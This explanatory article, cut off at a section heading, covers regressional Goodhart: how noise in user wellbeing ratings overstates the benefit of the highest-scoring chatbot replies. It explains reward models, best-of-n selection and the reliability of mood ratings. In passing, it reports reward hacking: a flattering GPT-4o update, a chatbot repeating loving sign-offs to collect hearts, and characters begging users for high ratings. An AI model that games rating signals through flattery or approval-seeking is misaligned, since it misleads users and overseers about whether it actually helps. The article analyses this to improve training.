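# Regressional Goodhart: how noise in users' wellbeing ratings misleads chatbot training

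## Ratings as training signals, and the terms needed

Regressional Goodhart is a statistical effect of selecting the highest-scoring options on an imperfect measure. Those options are on average worse than their scores suggest, because a high score comes partly from merit and partly from lucky error. The effect matters for chatbots because companies train them partly on user ratings, which all contain some error.

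Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a bad day at work. The chatbot sympathizes and suggests a walk, and the user taps a thumbs-up or moves a mood slider from 4 to 6. The company wants to know the reply's true effect, meaning how much it changed the user's wellbeing, but no rating measures that directly. The reply may have helped raise the rating to 6, but so may a friend's text message that arrived in the meantime, or a slip of the thumb. On another evening, the same user might have given the same reply a 5. Random error is the part of a rating that would vary, in no fixed direction, if the user rated the same thing again. Systematic error pushes the ratings of a certain kind of reply in the same direction every time, as would happen if users always scored agreement above honest advice. Collecting more ratings averages out random error but not systematic error.

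### Three kinds of signal

Thumbs and emoji reactions each apply to a single message. Users usually don't leave one, and when they do, it is soon after reading. The companion app Replika tells users that an upvote means the message made sense and they liked it. A longer press brings up Love, Funny, Offensive and Meaningless. None of these options refers to wellbeing, and a person can like a reply that does them no good.

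Mood check-ins record how a user feels at that moment, before, during or after a conversation. One Replika check-in interrupts a session with the question "How does this conversation make you feel?" and offers happy, neutral and sad as answers. Researchers tend to use finer scales. In *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, Sharp (2026) had users move sliders for anxiety, depression, happiness and confidence immediately before and after a short exercise. Before each session in the field study *MEM-STRESS* (2026), participants rated from 1 to 9 how pleasant, activated and in control they felt.

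Brief wellbeing scales cover much longer stretches of life. On the WHO-5, a World Health Organization questionnaire, people report how often each of five statements was true of them in the past two weeks, such as that they felt cheerful. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate how strongly they agree or disagree with five statements about their life as a whole. Neither scale has a statement about chatbots. Someone who exchanged 200 messages with a chatbot over two weeks would produce a single WHO-5 score, which would also reflect everything else that happened to them in that time.

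### What companies do with the signals

As of December 2026, companies are publicly known to train on only one of these signals, thumbs and reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users. OpenAI also monitored thumbs in small trials of new models before release, without training on them. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had since changed how it uses feedback, which leaves open whether ChatGPT's reward still uses thumbs.

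In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant to attract Love reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message, and tested them on live traffic. Replika, in an undated post, reports fine-tuning its language model on upvotes and downvotes, and warns that upvotes for agreeable messages can teach the model to agree too much. The reward used to train the therapy app Ash gives most weight to comparisons by clinical experts and also includes user ratings, return visits and linguistic cues, according to *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology*, a customer story by Nebius, the cloud company that supplies the app's computing. The story is promotional, so it is weaker evidence than a technical report, and it leaves unclear what exactly Ash's users rate.

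Some companies train on users' behaviour instead of their self-reports. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which Meta refined using reward models that predict engagement metrics. Engagement is also a proxy with its own errors, but companies can measure it without asking users questions.

Mood check-ins have so far been used for purposes other than training. Replika aggregates and monitors the answers to its session question. Sharp used the sliders to evaluate JEM, a rule-based chatbot with no language model to train. In *MEM-STRESS*, fixed code turned the ratings into a phrase and added it to the text the chatbot received. For example, an activation score of 3 or less became "you may feel drained or low on energy". A rating used this way can shape the next conversation without changing the model. Longer self-reports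 have mostly been used in research. For OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the MIT Media Lab followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks and collected self-reports of loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose training on wellbeing itself. They want companies to offer an opt-in mode that aims at long-term wellbeing, with follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Companies would first use the answers for evaluation, and would train on them only "where validated". Anderson and colleagues recommend the Satisfaction with Life Scale only for study-level evaluation. They answer the objection that long-term reports are too noisy, sparse and biased to train on by conceding that measurement is difficult, but pointing out that companies already optimize for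 engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives over the long run and which nobody audits. That is a fair reply to anyone who would leave things as they are, but it doesn't settle how much companies could optimize for noisy follow-up answers before the noise misled training.

### How a rating becomes a reward

Han and colleagues describe in unusual detail how a user's tap leads to a changed chatbot. They first chose hearts as their signal, partly because hearts predicted return visits, but they did not check hearts against wellbeing. Among first-day users, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

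Users leave a heart on about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues labelled each reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not, so a reply the user loved but left unmarked gets the same label as one the user hated. They assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, and oversampled replies with hearts until these made up 10% of the set.

A label covers one reply that one user has already seen, but during training the chatbot writes a great many new replies that no user will ever see. To score them, training uses a reward model, which learns from ratings or comparisons to predict how people will rate a reply. Han and colleagues took a small language model, replaced its output layer with a classifier, and trained it to estimate the probability of a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average prediction on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated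 at 0.95 with the change in hearts among real users. But this correlation compares averages for whole chatbots, and a reward model can rank chatbots well while predicting ratings poorly for many individual replies.

Other reward models learn from pairs of replies to the same prompt. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

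P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. However the reward model was trained, its output is now used in place of the true effect. A number used this way is called a proxy score. Companies often combine several proxy scores. For example, Han and colleagues weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and added hearts at a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

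Best-of-n is the simplest way to use a proxy score. The system generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score, which doesn't require changing the chatbot. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), the companion-chatbot company Chai Research did this with live users, showing each one the reply its reward model scored highest. Han and colleagues used the same selection in training. For roughly 10,000 steps, they drew four replies to a prompt and updated the chatbot on the highest-scoring one.

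Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot's own habits. As OpenAI describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company's reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely in future. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which contains a brake:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

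Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x, π is the chatbot in training, and π_ref is a reference copy, usually the chatbot before this training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's distribution of replies has moved from the reference copy's. To compute it, one samples replies from the chatbot in training, divides each reply's probability under that chatbot by its probability under the reference copy, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 1 nat, a typical reply from the chatbot in training is about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference copy.

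The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the original model. If training reached the exact optimum, each reply's old probability would be multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's score, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A reply that got a high score through error would therefore have its probability multiplied by the same factor as a reply that merited that score.

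### Measuring the pressure

For best-of-n the KL divergence follows from n alone. Rank all the replies the chatbot might give by proxy score, and let u be a reply's position from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). An ordinary reply is equally likely to fall anywhere on that line. The best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the winning replies, or log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average equals −1/n, so

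KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also state it. The formula is exact as long as no two replies tie.

| n | KL in nats | An example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | each selection in the training by Han and colleagues |
| 64 | 3.17 | WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | the main best-of-n experiments of Gao and colleagues |
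| 60,000 | 10.0 | a later test by Gao and colleagues of their predictions |

Going from 1,000 candidates to 60,000 adds only about 4 nats of KL divergence, which is why OpenAI, in an explanation of the method, considers best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimization and uses reinforcement learning for larger amounts. The figure of 0.64 nats for n = 4 covers a single selection. In training like that of Han and colleagues, each selection starts from a chatbot that earlier selections have already changed, so the total can grow well past 0.64 nats, and a KL penalty is meant to limit it.

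The formula does not depend on the quality of the proxy score. Choosing the best of four responses gives a KL of 0.64 nats whether the score comes from a perfect gauge of wellbeing or from a reward model that has learned nothing useful. KL and n therefore measure optimization pressure, or how hard the system maximizes the proxy score, but not how much the user gains from a given amount of pressure.

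### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern seen in past data is likely to break down once the authorities use it to control the economy. Today the idea is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains why the measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. All four could affect a company that wants its chatbot to help people after a bad day and judges its replies by where users leave a mood slider.

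- Regressional: the replies with the highest slider scores got them partly because their users happened to cheer up for other reasons, so the replies help less than the scores suggest.
- Extremal: among ordinary replies the warmer ones help more and score higher, but the very highest scores go to a gushing flattery that hardly occurred in the original data, and out there a higher score no longer goes with more help.
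- Causal: the company notices that good conversations tend to end in a joke and makes the chatbot close with one every time, which lifts the slider without making the conversation any better.
- Adversarial: outside developers who write characters for the app learn that it ranks them by slider score, and have their characters beg for a high one.

These variants often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant note, and it can be hard to tell which one explains a real case. Han and colleagues found that users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly. When they optimized hard for hearts, the chatbot began repeating sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The causal variant seems the best fit, since a fond goodbye may be a sign of a good conversation, but adding one does not make the conversation good. This explanation does not require random error, and neither more ratings nor more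 careful ones would have prevented the behavior.

Regressional Goodhart, unlike the other three kinds, requires only an imperfect measure and a choice based on it. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as the most fundamental of the four and as unavoidable, because any inexact measure diverges from the goal among the top scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of rational agents, describes it as seemingly the easiest to beat: "just use Bayes!" These views are compatible because a company cannot stop its top-scoring replies from falling short of their scores, but if it knows how much of the spread in the scores is error, it can calculate the expected shortfall in advance and adjust for it.

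## Why the top-scoring reply owes part of its score to error

Suppose a chatbot has written 100 different replies to a user who had a bad day at work, and each would lift the user's mood by exactly half a point on the slider. The company doesn't know this, so it shows each reply to a different user in the same situation and scores the reply by the change in that user's slider. Because the ratings contain random error, the scores scatter around 0.5. Say the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The company then keeps the highest-scoring reply.

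On average, the winning reply will score about 3.0 points, six times its true effect. The highest of n scores falls below a given value only if all n scores do. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) shows that if each score has probability F of falling below that value, the highest has probability Fⁿ. For 100 normal errors, the largest has an even chance of exceeding 2.46 standard deviations, and its mean is 2.51. Because all 100 replies have the same true effect, the winner's whole lead over the average reply is error. If the company showed the winning reply to 100 new users, their sliders would rise by about half a point on average.

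Each rating in this example is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero if the company could repeat the rating many times. The bias comes from choosing the top-scoring reply, which tends to pick out the user whose friend happened to text at the right moment. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same problem in decision analysis, where an organization estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. With three equally good options, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten, by 1.54.

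The overestimate does not depend on the options being equally good or the errors being normally distributed. Ben-Haim proves this by comparing the highest-scoring option, A, with the truly best option, B. A's score is at least as high as B's, and its true value is at most as high, so A's error (its score minus its true value) is at least as high as B's. B is the best option whatever the ratings turn out to be, so its error averages zero. A's error must therefore average zero or more.

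The size of the overestimate depends on how far apart the options' true values are. Smith and Winkler also calculated it for three options with evenly spaced true values. The figures in their article were too low, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation of error apart, the corrected overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the overestimate falls to 0.07, and the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time. The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, because their scores then differ only because of error.

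Only errors that differ between the competing replies can affect which one wins. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's estimate is too high on average. If both estimates always err together, the winner's is too high only half the time, and its error averages zero. Likewise, if one cheerful user rated four replies and added a point to each, the extra point would not help any of them win.

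### Splitting a score into true effect and error

Real replies do differ in their true effects, so a high score is evidence of merit as well as luck. Write T for a reply's true effect, Z for the random error in its rating, and S for its score:

S = T + Z

Assume that among the replies the chatbot might give to a prompt, T follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ_T². Assume also that Z is normal with mean zero, that its variance σ_Z² is the same for every reply, and that it is independent of T. The reliability of the score, written ρ, is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between replies:

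ρ = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_Z²)

Now take all the replies that received some score s and ask for their average true effect. The trick is to look at the quantity T − ρS. Its covariance with S is σ_T² − ρ(σ_T² + σ_Z²), which is zero because of how ρ is defined. When two variables are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so T − ρS has the same average at every score, namely μ − ρμ. Adding back ρs gives

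E[T | S = s] = μ + ρ(s − μ)

The left side is the expected true effect of a reply whose score is s. If the reliability is 0.6 and a reply scores 5 points above the average, its expected true effect is 3 points above the average, and the other 2 points are expected error. Likewise, a reply that scores 5 points below the average has an expected true effect only 3 points below it, because error probably lowered its score. The true effects of individual replies vary around these expectations, with a standard deviation √(1 − ρ) times that of true effects across all replies.

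Psychologists use the same formula to estimate what a person would score on a test without random error. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, credits it to a 1947 statistics book by Truman Kelley, and writes it as a weighted average:

estimated true score = (1 − ρ) × group mean + ρ × observed score

A student who gets 90 on a test with reliability 0.8, in a class that averages 70, has an estimated true score of 86. If the reliability were 1, the estimate would be 90, and if it were 0, every student's estimate would be 70.

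Brennan's note explains how scores can be right on average for each person and still be too high for the people at the top. Classical test theory assumes that errors average zero in any group of examinees, but only if nobody chose the group by its scores. A teacher who picks out everyone who got 90 breaks that condition, and so does a company that keeps the highest-scoring of 100 replies. Brennan adds that the estimate of a student's true score depends on the group used. A student who belongs to two groups with different averages has two estimates, and adjusting each student's score toward the average of their own group can change the ranking. The ranking of replies could also change if a company pulled the scores of jokes toward the average for jokes and the scores of advice toward the average for advice.

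In test theory, a person's true score is defined as the average score they would get if they could repeat the test endlessly, so it includes any systematic error. Applied to ratings, Kelley's formula therefore estimates a reply's long-run average rating. That average equals the reply's true effect on wellbeing only if the ratings contain no systematic error, which is the same as assuming that Z averages zero for every reply.

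Gao and colleagues give the same formula as their model of regressional Goodhart, with the gold reward in place of the true effect and the reward model's score in place of the rating. Their version also subtracts the average error, so adding a constant to every score makes no difference. They prove that the formula is exact when the true values and errors are both normal. It is approximately right when only the true values are normal, provided the errors stay within narrow bounds. In their interpretation, optimization increases the gold reward and the noise in proportion to their variances. With a reliability of 0.6, 60% of the increase in the reward model's score is an increase in the gold reward.

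### The best of 100 replies

If the true effects of the 100 replies have a standard deviation of 1 unit, their scores have a standard deviation of 1/√ρ units, because error adds to the spread. The highest of the 100 scores lies 2.51 of these standard deviations, or 2.51/√ρ units, above the average. Multiplying this distance by ρ gives the top-scoring reply's expected true effect, 2.51 × √ρ units above the average.

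| Reliability | Winner's score above average | Winner's true effect above average | Share of the lead that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 4.58 | 1.37 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 7.93 | 0.79 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 25.08 | 0.25 | 99% |

At a reliability of 0.6, the company would expect an improvement of 3.24 units and get 1.94. That is 77% of the gain from perfect ratings, because the real gain is proportional to the square root of the reliability. At a reliability of 0.01, the winner scores about 25 units above average but is only a quarter of a unit better, a tenth of the gain from perfect ratings. This case is close to the thought experiment with identical replies.

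The two middle columns show that as ratings get noisier, the winner scores higher but helps less. A company that compared two ways of rating replies on the same scale, and picked the one whose winners scored higher, would end up with the worse method.

### The choice stands and the forecast fails

Under these assumptions, correcting the scores would not change which reply wins. The formula is a straight line that rises with the score, so it keeps the replies in the same order, and the reply with the highest score also has the highest expected true effect. That reply may well not actually be the best of the 100, but no other way of choosing by the same ratings would do better on average.

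A naive estimate of the chosen option's outcome will be too optimistic, but the choice itself is not a bad one. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, makes this point about decisions in general. Gelman's example is a decision in two stages. Chance first puts the decision-maker into one of several situations, and the decision-maker then picks the option with the higher estimated payoff. Averaging the winning estimates over all the situations overstates what the whole plan is worth.

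Choosing a reply for each prompt has the same structure. Suppose a company picked the best of 100 replies for each of 10,000 prompts, at a reliability of 0.6, and averaged the 10,000 winning scores. The average would be very precise but about 1.3 units too high. More prompts would not help, because for each prompt the selection favours replies whose scores were raised by error. This bias matters if the company wants to know whether the selected replies are good enough to justify a release, or whether they help more than those of an older chatbot selected with less noise, but not if it only wants to know which reply to send. A simple remedy is to collect fresh ratings of the winners, which played no part in the selection and so are not biased by it.

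Choosing from more replies also continues to improve the result. The expected maximum of n normal draws grows with n, and the winner's expected true effect grows in the same proportion. At a reliability of 0.6, the top-rated of 4 replies is on average truly 0.80 units better than the average reply, the top-rated of 100 is 1.94 units better, and the top-rated of 1,000 is 2.51 units better. The company would gain the same 2.51 units by choosing among 100 replies with perfect ratings, so at this reliability ten times as many candidates make up for the noise. At a reliability of 0.01, no feasible number of candidates would make up for it. The top-rated of 1,000 is only 0.32 units better than the average reply, and the company would need more than 10⁸⁰ candidates to reach 1.94.

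The ratio of true gain to gain in score stays at ρ however many candidates there are, but the gap between the two widens. At a reliability of 0.6, it grows from about 0.5 units with 4 candidates to 1.7 with 1,000. Scores also predict true effects less well among the top-scoring replies. The correlation between score and true effect is √0.6, or 0.77, among all replies, but about 0.36 among the top-scoring 1%, because these replies have similar scores while their true effects still differ widely. A researcher who looked only at the top replies might conclude that the rating had stopped working, even though selecting by it had produced replies far better than average.

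Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how well this simple picture describes real reward models. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of a human rater to compare pairs of replies, drawn from 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts. They then trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of these comparisons and optimized against them. Their formula for the resulting gain explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They conclude that optimizing a reward resembles choosing among independent normal variables using noisy preferences. This is good evidence for using normal distributions as a starting point, though the rater was a model and was not judging anyone's wellbeing.

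Aouad and colleagues also give two limits on the gain. If true rewards are normally distributed, no method can raise their average by more than √(2·KL) standard deviations, however good the ratings. The best of 100 has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, so its limit is 2.69 standard deviations, and best-of-n with perfect ratings comes close to that. The second limit depends on the number of comparisons in the training data and grows only with the square root of that number's logarithm. Once the gain reaches this limit, further selection doesn't increase it. The second limit does not apply to the best-of-n calculation above, which assumes that every new candidate gets its own rating rather than a reward model's prediction.

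### Regression to the mean and the two curses

The oldest name for this effect is regression to the mean. In 1889, Francis Galton described how it follows from imprecise measurement. Whatever scores extremely high or low once tends to score closer to the average the next time. Measurement error alone is enough to cause this, even if no one chooses a reply. If a company re-rated all 100 replies, the top scores would fall and the bottom scores would rise, although the replies had not changed.

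In auctions, this effect is called the winner's curse. When bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest estimate is usually too high, and the winner tends to overpay. Thaler (1988) describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson had business students at Boston University submit sealed bids for jars of coins and other small objects. They ran 48 auctions, and every jar was worth $8, which the students didn't know. As with the 100 identical replies, the true value was the same for everyone, so the students' estimates of a jar could differ only because of their errors. When contractors bid on a job, the lowest bidder wins and is likely to have underestimated the cost.

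As Gelman notes, the optimizer's curse is mathematically similar to the winner's curse. It doesn't require rival bidders, only one person with several noisy estimates. Best-of-n fits this description, although Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, say that methods like best-of-n suffer from the winner's curse. They explain that having more candidates raises the chance of choosing a reply whose proxy score greatly overstates its quality.

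Khalaf and colleagues also use the term for a separate and worse problem, in which the true reward rises at first and then collapses as selection gets stronger. This doesn't happen in the normal model, where the overestimate grows without limit but the true effect never falls. Of the four ways Khalaf and colleagues say the true reward can respond to stronger selection, the normal model fits steady improvement. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their formula. If regressional Goodhart of this kind were the only problem, the gold reward would rise whenever the proxy score did. When the gold reward fell in their experiments, they inferred that either the noise violated the assumptions or another kind of Goodhart was at work.

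### How benign the effect is

Scott Garrabrant considers regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four variants. Garrabrant argues that when it is the only problem, one should still choose the option with the highest proxy score. That score will be an overestimate, but the option is better in expectation than those with lower scores. With the extremal variant, by contrast, repeatedly choosing the highest score may do harm.

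The argument assumes that regressional Goodhart is the only form of Goodhart's law at work, which a company cannot tell from the scores. It also assumes that the expected true effect rises with the score all the way to the top. This second assumption holds if true effects and rating errors are normally distributed and the errors have the same variance for every reply, but unbiased ratings alone don't guarantee it. If some replies have much noisier ratings than others, or if the errors are occasionally enormous, the reply with the highest score may not have the highest expected true effect.

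A weaker form of the claim requires only that every reply's error comes from the same distribution, whatever its shape, and is independent of the reply's true effect. Raising a reply's true effect while leaving its error alone can then never lower its chance of winning, so the winner's expected true effect is at least average. A company that selected on pure noise would waste its effort, but its users would be no worse off than with a randomly chosen reply. "Benign" describes only the direction of the effect, since at a reliability of 0.01 the company still loses nine tenths of the gain it could have had.

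The Bayesian remedy in *Embedded Agency* corrects the false forecast. It combines each score with a prior, a probability distribution for the true effect before any rating comes in. For normal variables, the average of the updated distribution is μ + ρ(s − μ), so Kelley's formula is a Bayesian estimate. Smith and Winkler propose the same remedy for decision analysis, which is to estimate each option's value this way and choose the option with the highest estimate. If the prior is right, the winner will on average be as good as its estimate, however many options it beat, because each estimate is already the average true value given all the scores and the choice uses no other information.

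The remedy depends on the prior, as *Embedded Agency* acknowledges. Bayesian estimates are often too hard to compute, and they can be trusted only if we assume realizability, which means roughly that the prior allows for the true state of affairs. Ben-Haim raises a more practical objection, asking where the decision-maker is supposed to get these distributions. For ratings under the normal model, the decision-maker needs only two numbers, the average and the reliability.

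A perfect prior sometimes leads to a better choice, but not always, because the scores contain limited information. *Embedded Agency* gives an example in which the true value is normal with a variance of 1, and the proxy is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal odds. Because the true value is almost never more than a few units from zero, a score of 11 must mean a true value of 1, and a score of −8 a true value of 2. A Bayesian therefore picks the option that scored −8, even though its raw score is lower.

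The reliability in this example is 1/101, or just under 0.01, almost the same as in the last row of the table. With normal error, choosing the best of 100 at that reliability gains 0.25 units. Here, picking the highest raw score gains about 2.25, because it selects the best of the half of the options that happened to get the +10. A Bayesian would gain 2.51, as with perfect ratings. Two scores with the same reliability can therefore differ ninefold in how much selection gains from them, and Kelley's formula would badly underestimate the winner in this example.

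The errors in ordinary ratings have no such pattern, so how far to trust a winner depends on the ratings' reliability, which the company can't work out from the scores alone. Suppose it rates each of 100 replies once, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point on the mood slider. The winner will be about 2.5 points above the average. If the reliability is 0.6, the company should expect a real gain of 1.5 points, and if it is 0.01, a gain of 0.025 points. The same set of scores is consistent with either reliability. To tell which is right, the company would have to rate the same replies more than once or use outside evidence on how much such ratings vary.

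## How reliable brief wellbeing self-reports are

Survey researchers have measured the random error in wellbeing ratings since the 1970s. Most reliability estimates for a single question about mood or life satisfaction fall between about 0.6 and 0.75, while five-question scales usually reach about 0.8. These figures describe how well ratings distinguish between people, or between moments in one person's life. The same ratings may not distinguish between chatbot replies equally well.

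A measure can be better at distinguishing between people than between one person's feelings at different times. In *Assessing the Internal Consistency Reliability of Ecological Momentary Assessment Measures*, Castro-Alvarez, Zhou and colleagues (2025) define between-person reliability as the reliability of each person's average over many reports, and within-person reliability as how well the reports capture one person's real ups and downs. In *A Coordinated Analysis of Variance in Affect in Daily Life*, Scott, Sliwinski and colleagues (2020) calculated both for seven studies, in which 2,103 people gave about 45,000 reports of their feelings on scales with several questions. Between-person reliability was at least 0.96, because averaging many reports leaves little random error. Within-person reliability ranged from 0.73 to 0.91. The within-person figure is more relevant to a chatbot company,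 because a mood check-in after one conversation is a single report.

### How researchers estimate reliability

The most direct way to measure reliability is a test–retest correlation, which means asking the same people the same question twice and correlating their answers. As before, each answer is a true value plus a random error. If the true values stay the same and the two errors are unrelated, the answers vary together only because of the true values, so their covariance is σ_T². Dividing this by the total variance, σ_T² + σ_Z², gives the reliability.

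Measuring internal consistency takes only one sitting but requires several questions on the same subject. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, rises with the number of questions and the average correlation between them. Anything that moves all the answers together counts as true variation, including a bad mood that lasts only as long as the questionnaire. Alpha can therefore be high even if the answers change a lot between occasions. The Satisfaction with Life Scale had an alpha of 0.88 or 0.89 in each of the four survey rounds that *Modeling Bivariate Change in Individual Differences* analyses, but the correlation across rounds for each of its five statements was only 0.55 to 0.58.

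Part of that instability may be real. If people's lives change between two tests, their answers should change too, and a plain retest correlation counts the change as error. Let c be the correlation between the true values on the two occasions. The covariance of the answers is then c·σ_T² instead of σ_T², so

test–retest correlation = c × ρ

If the reliability is 0.75 and people's true values on two occasions correlate at 0.8, their answers will correlate at 0.60. A researcher who took 0.60 for the reliability would conclude that 40% of the variance was error, when only 25% was. Real change had this effect among Canadians who rated their lives in 1977 and again in 1979. Their two ratings correlated at about 0.50 if they reported no major changes in their lives, and substantially lower if they did.

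Two rounds of answers are not enough to separate c from ρ, but three can be. Suppose true life satisfaction correlates at c from one year to the next, and at c² over two years because each year's changes build on the last. Answers one year apart will then correlate at cρ and answers two years apart at c²ρ. Multiplying the two one-year correlations and dividing by the two-year correlation gives

(cρ × cρ) / (c²ρ) = ρ

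For example, if the one-year correlations are both 0.56 and the two-year correlation is 0.45, the reliability is about 0.70. Random error lowers all three correlations by the same factor, while real change lowers the two-year correlation more than the others. Panel studies, which interview the same people year after year, let researchers fit fuller versions of this model that usually add a part of life satisfaction that never changes.

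### Ratings of a passing mood

The two simpler methods of estimating reliability don't work for a single question about mood. Internal consistency requires at least two questions, and an ordinary retest requires a quantity that doesn't change between measurements. If someone rates their happiness at 70 in the morning and 55 in the afternoon, the difference could be measurement error or a real change in mood.

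Dejonckheere, Demeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the reliability of single-item momentary affective measurements in experience sampling*, found two ways to separate error in ratings from real changes in mood. One is to repeat a question within the same short survey, so that the mood has no time to change. The other is to send a second survey after a short delay. Ratings differ more after longer delays because moods change, so the researchers extrapolate the differences back to a delay of zero, where any remaining difference must be error.

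To turn such differences into a reliability, note that if the mood is the same both times, the two ratings differ only by their errors. The average squared difference is then twice the error variance. Leertouwer and Schuurman (2025), in *Reliability for single item measures*, give the resulting formulas:

error variance = average of (first rating − repeat)² / 2

reliability = 1 − error variance / total variance

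If the average squared difference between repeat ratings on a 0–100 slider is 100, the error has a variance of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the person's ratings over the week have a variance of 200, the within-person reliability is 0.75.

Dejonckheere and colleagues applied both methods to people's ratings in daily life. The error was almost a tenth of the scale and made up about 27% of the variability, which implies a reliability of about 0.73. Dejonckheere gives more detail in *How do you assess the reliability of single-item ratings in ESM / EMA?* (2026), an article for users of the survey app m-Path. For a week, 91 people from the general population received ten prompts a day and rated six positive and six negative emotions on 0–100 sliders. Each survey repeated one randomly chosen emotion, and the two ratings, given seconds apart, differed by about 8 points. That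 would be about 0.8 points on the 0–10 mood slider from the earlier examples.

Ratings near either end of the slider contained less error because the end limited how far off they could be. Ratings of negative emotions were often slightly more reliable than ratings of positive ones because most people rated negative emotions close to zero. Personality made little difference to reliability. Conscientious participants were not much more consistent than others, so a company could not remove most of the noise by using only its careful users' ratings.

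The 27% figure could be too high or too low. Leertouwer and Schuurman point out that a mood can change even within a survey, and the method counts that real change as error. But people may also remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which hides error. When only seconds separate the two answers, memory seems to be the bigger problem, so the true share of error may well be above 27%.

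The main alternative uses ordinary mood reports without repeated questions. It assumes that real moods partly carry over from one report to the next, while slips of the finger do not. It counts whatever doesn't carry over as error. Leertouwer and Schuurman explain that this tends to underestimate reliability. A biscuit eaten just before the afternoon report may cause real pleasure that has gone by evening, and the model would treat that pleasure as noise. They conclude that there is no gold standard for measuring the reliability of single questions. *Estimating the Reliability of Emotion Measures over Very Short Intervals* (2018) offers one argument for repeating questions within a survey. It compared methods and found that estimates from these immediate retests were more closely related to other signs of a question's quality than estimates from factor analysis, which uses the correlations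 between different questions.

In other studies of daily life, researchers attributed anywhere from 10% to 50% of the variation in people's feelings to error, according to *Chasing consistency* (Vanhasbroeck, Vanbelle and colleagues, 2023). To get more control over what people felt, Vanhasbroeck and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,398 participants. On each turn, a participant opened one of four doors, won or lost between 10 and 50 pence, and rated their feelings. The wins and losses did not depend on the choice of door. Each participant went through the same sequence of 28 outcomes five times without being told, so their ratings should have repeated too.

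The experiment also compared six rating scales. Some participants used one slider from very negative to very positive, some used separate sliders for positive and negative feelings, and others clicked on a grid that recorded both at once. Each version came in continuous and stepped forms. Consistency was almost the same for all six, although participants found the single slider the easiest to use and the most accurate. A company is therefore unlikely to get much cleaner data by redesigning its slider. The result may not extend to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because they offer only two options and even the stepped scales had nine positions from one end to the other.

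Vanhasbroeck and colleagues conclude that at least 16% of the variation was error. This minimum comes from the most consistent quantity they measured, how strongly each person's mood followed their wins and losses over a sequence of 28 ratings, which had a consistency of 0.84. For single ratings, consistency was 0.58 for telling outcomes apart and 0.34 for telling people apart by their general mood. These two figures probably overstate random error, because the calculation counts real differences in how people react to the same win as error. The design also assumes that a loss feels the same the fifth time as the first.

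### Questions about life as a whole

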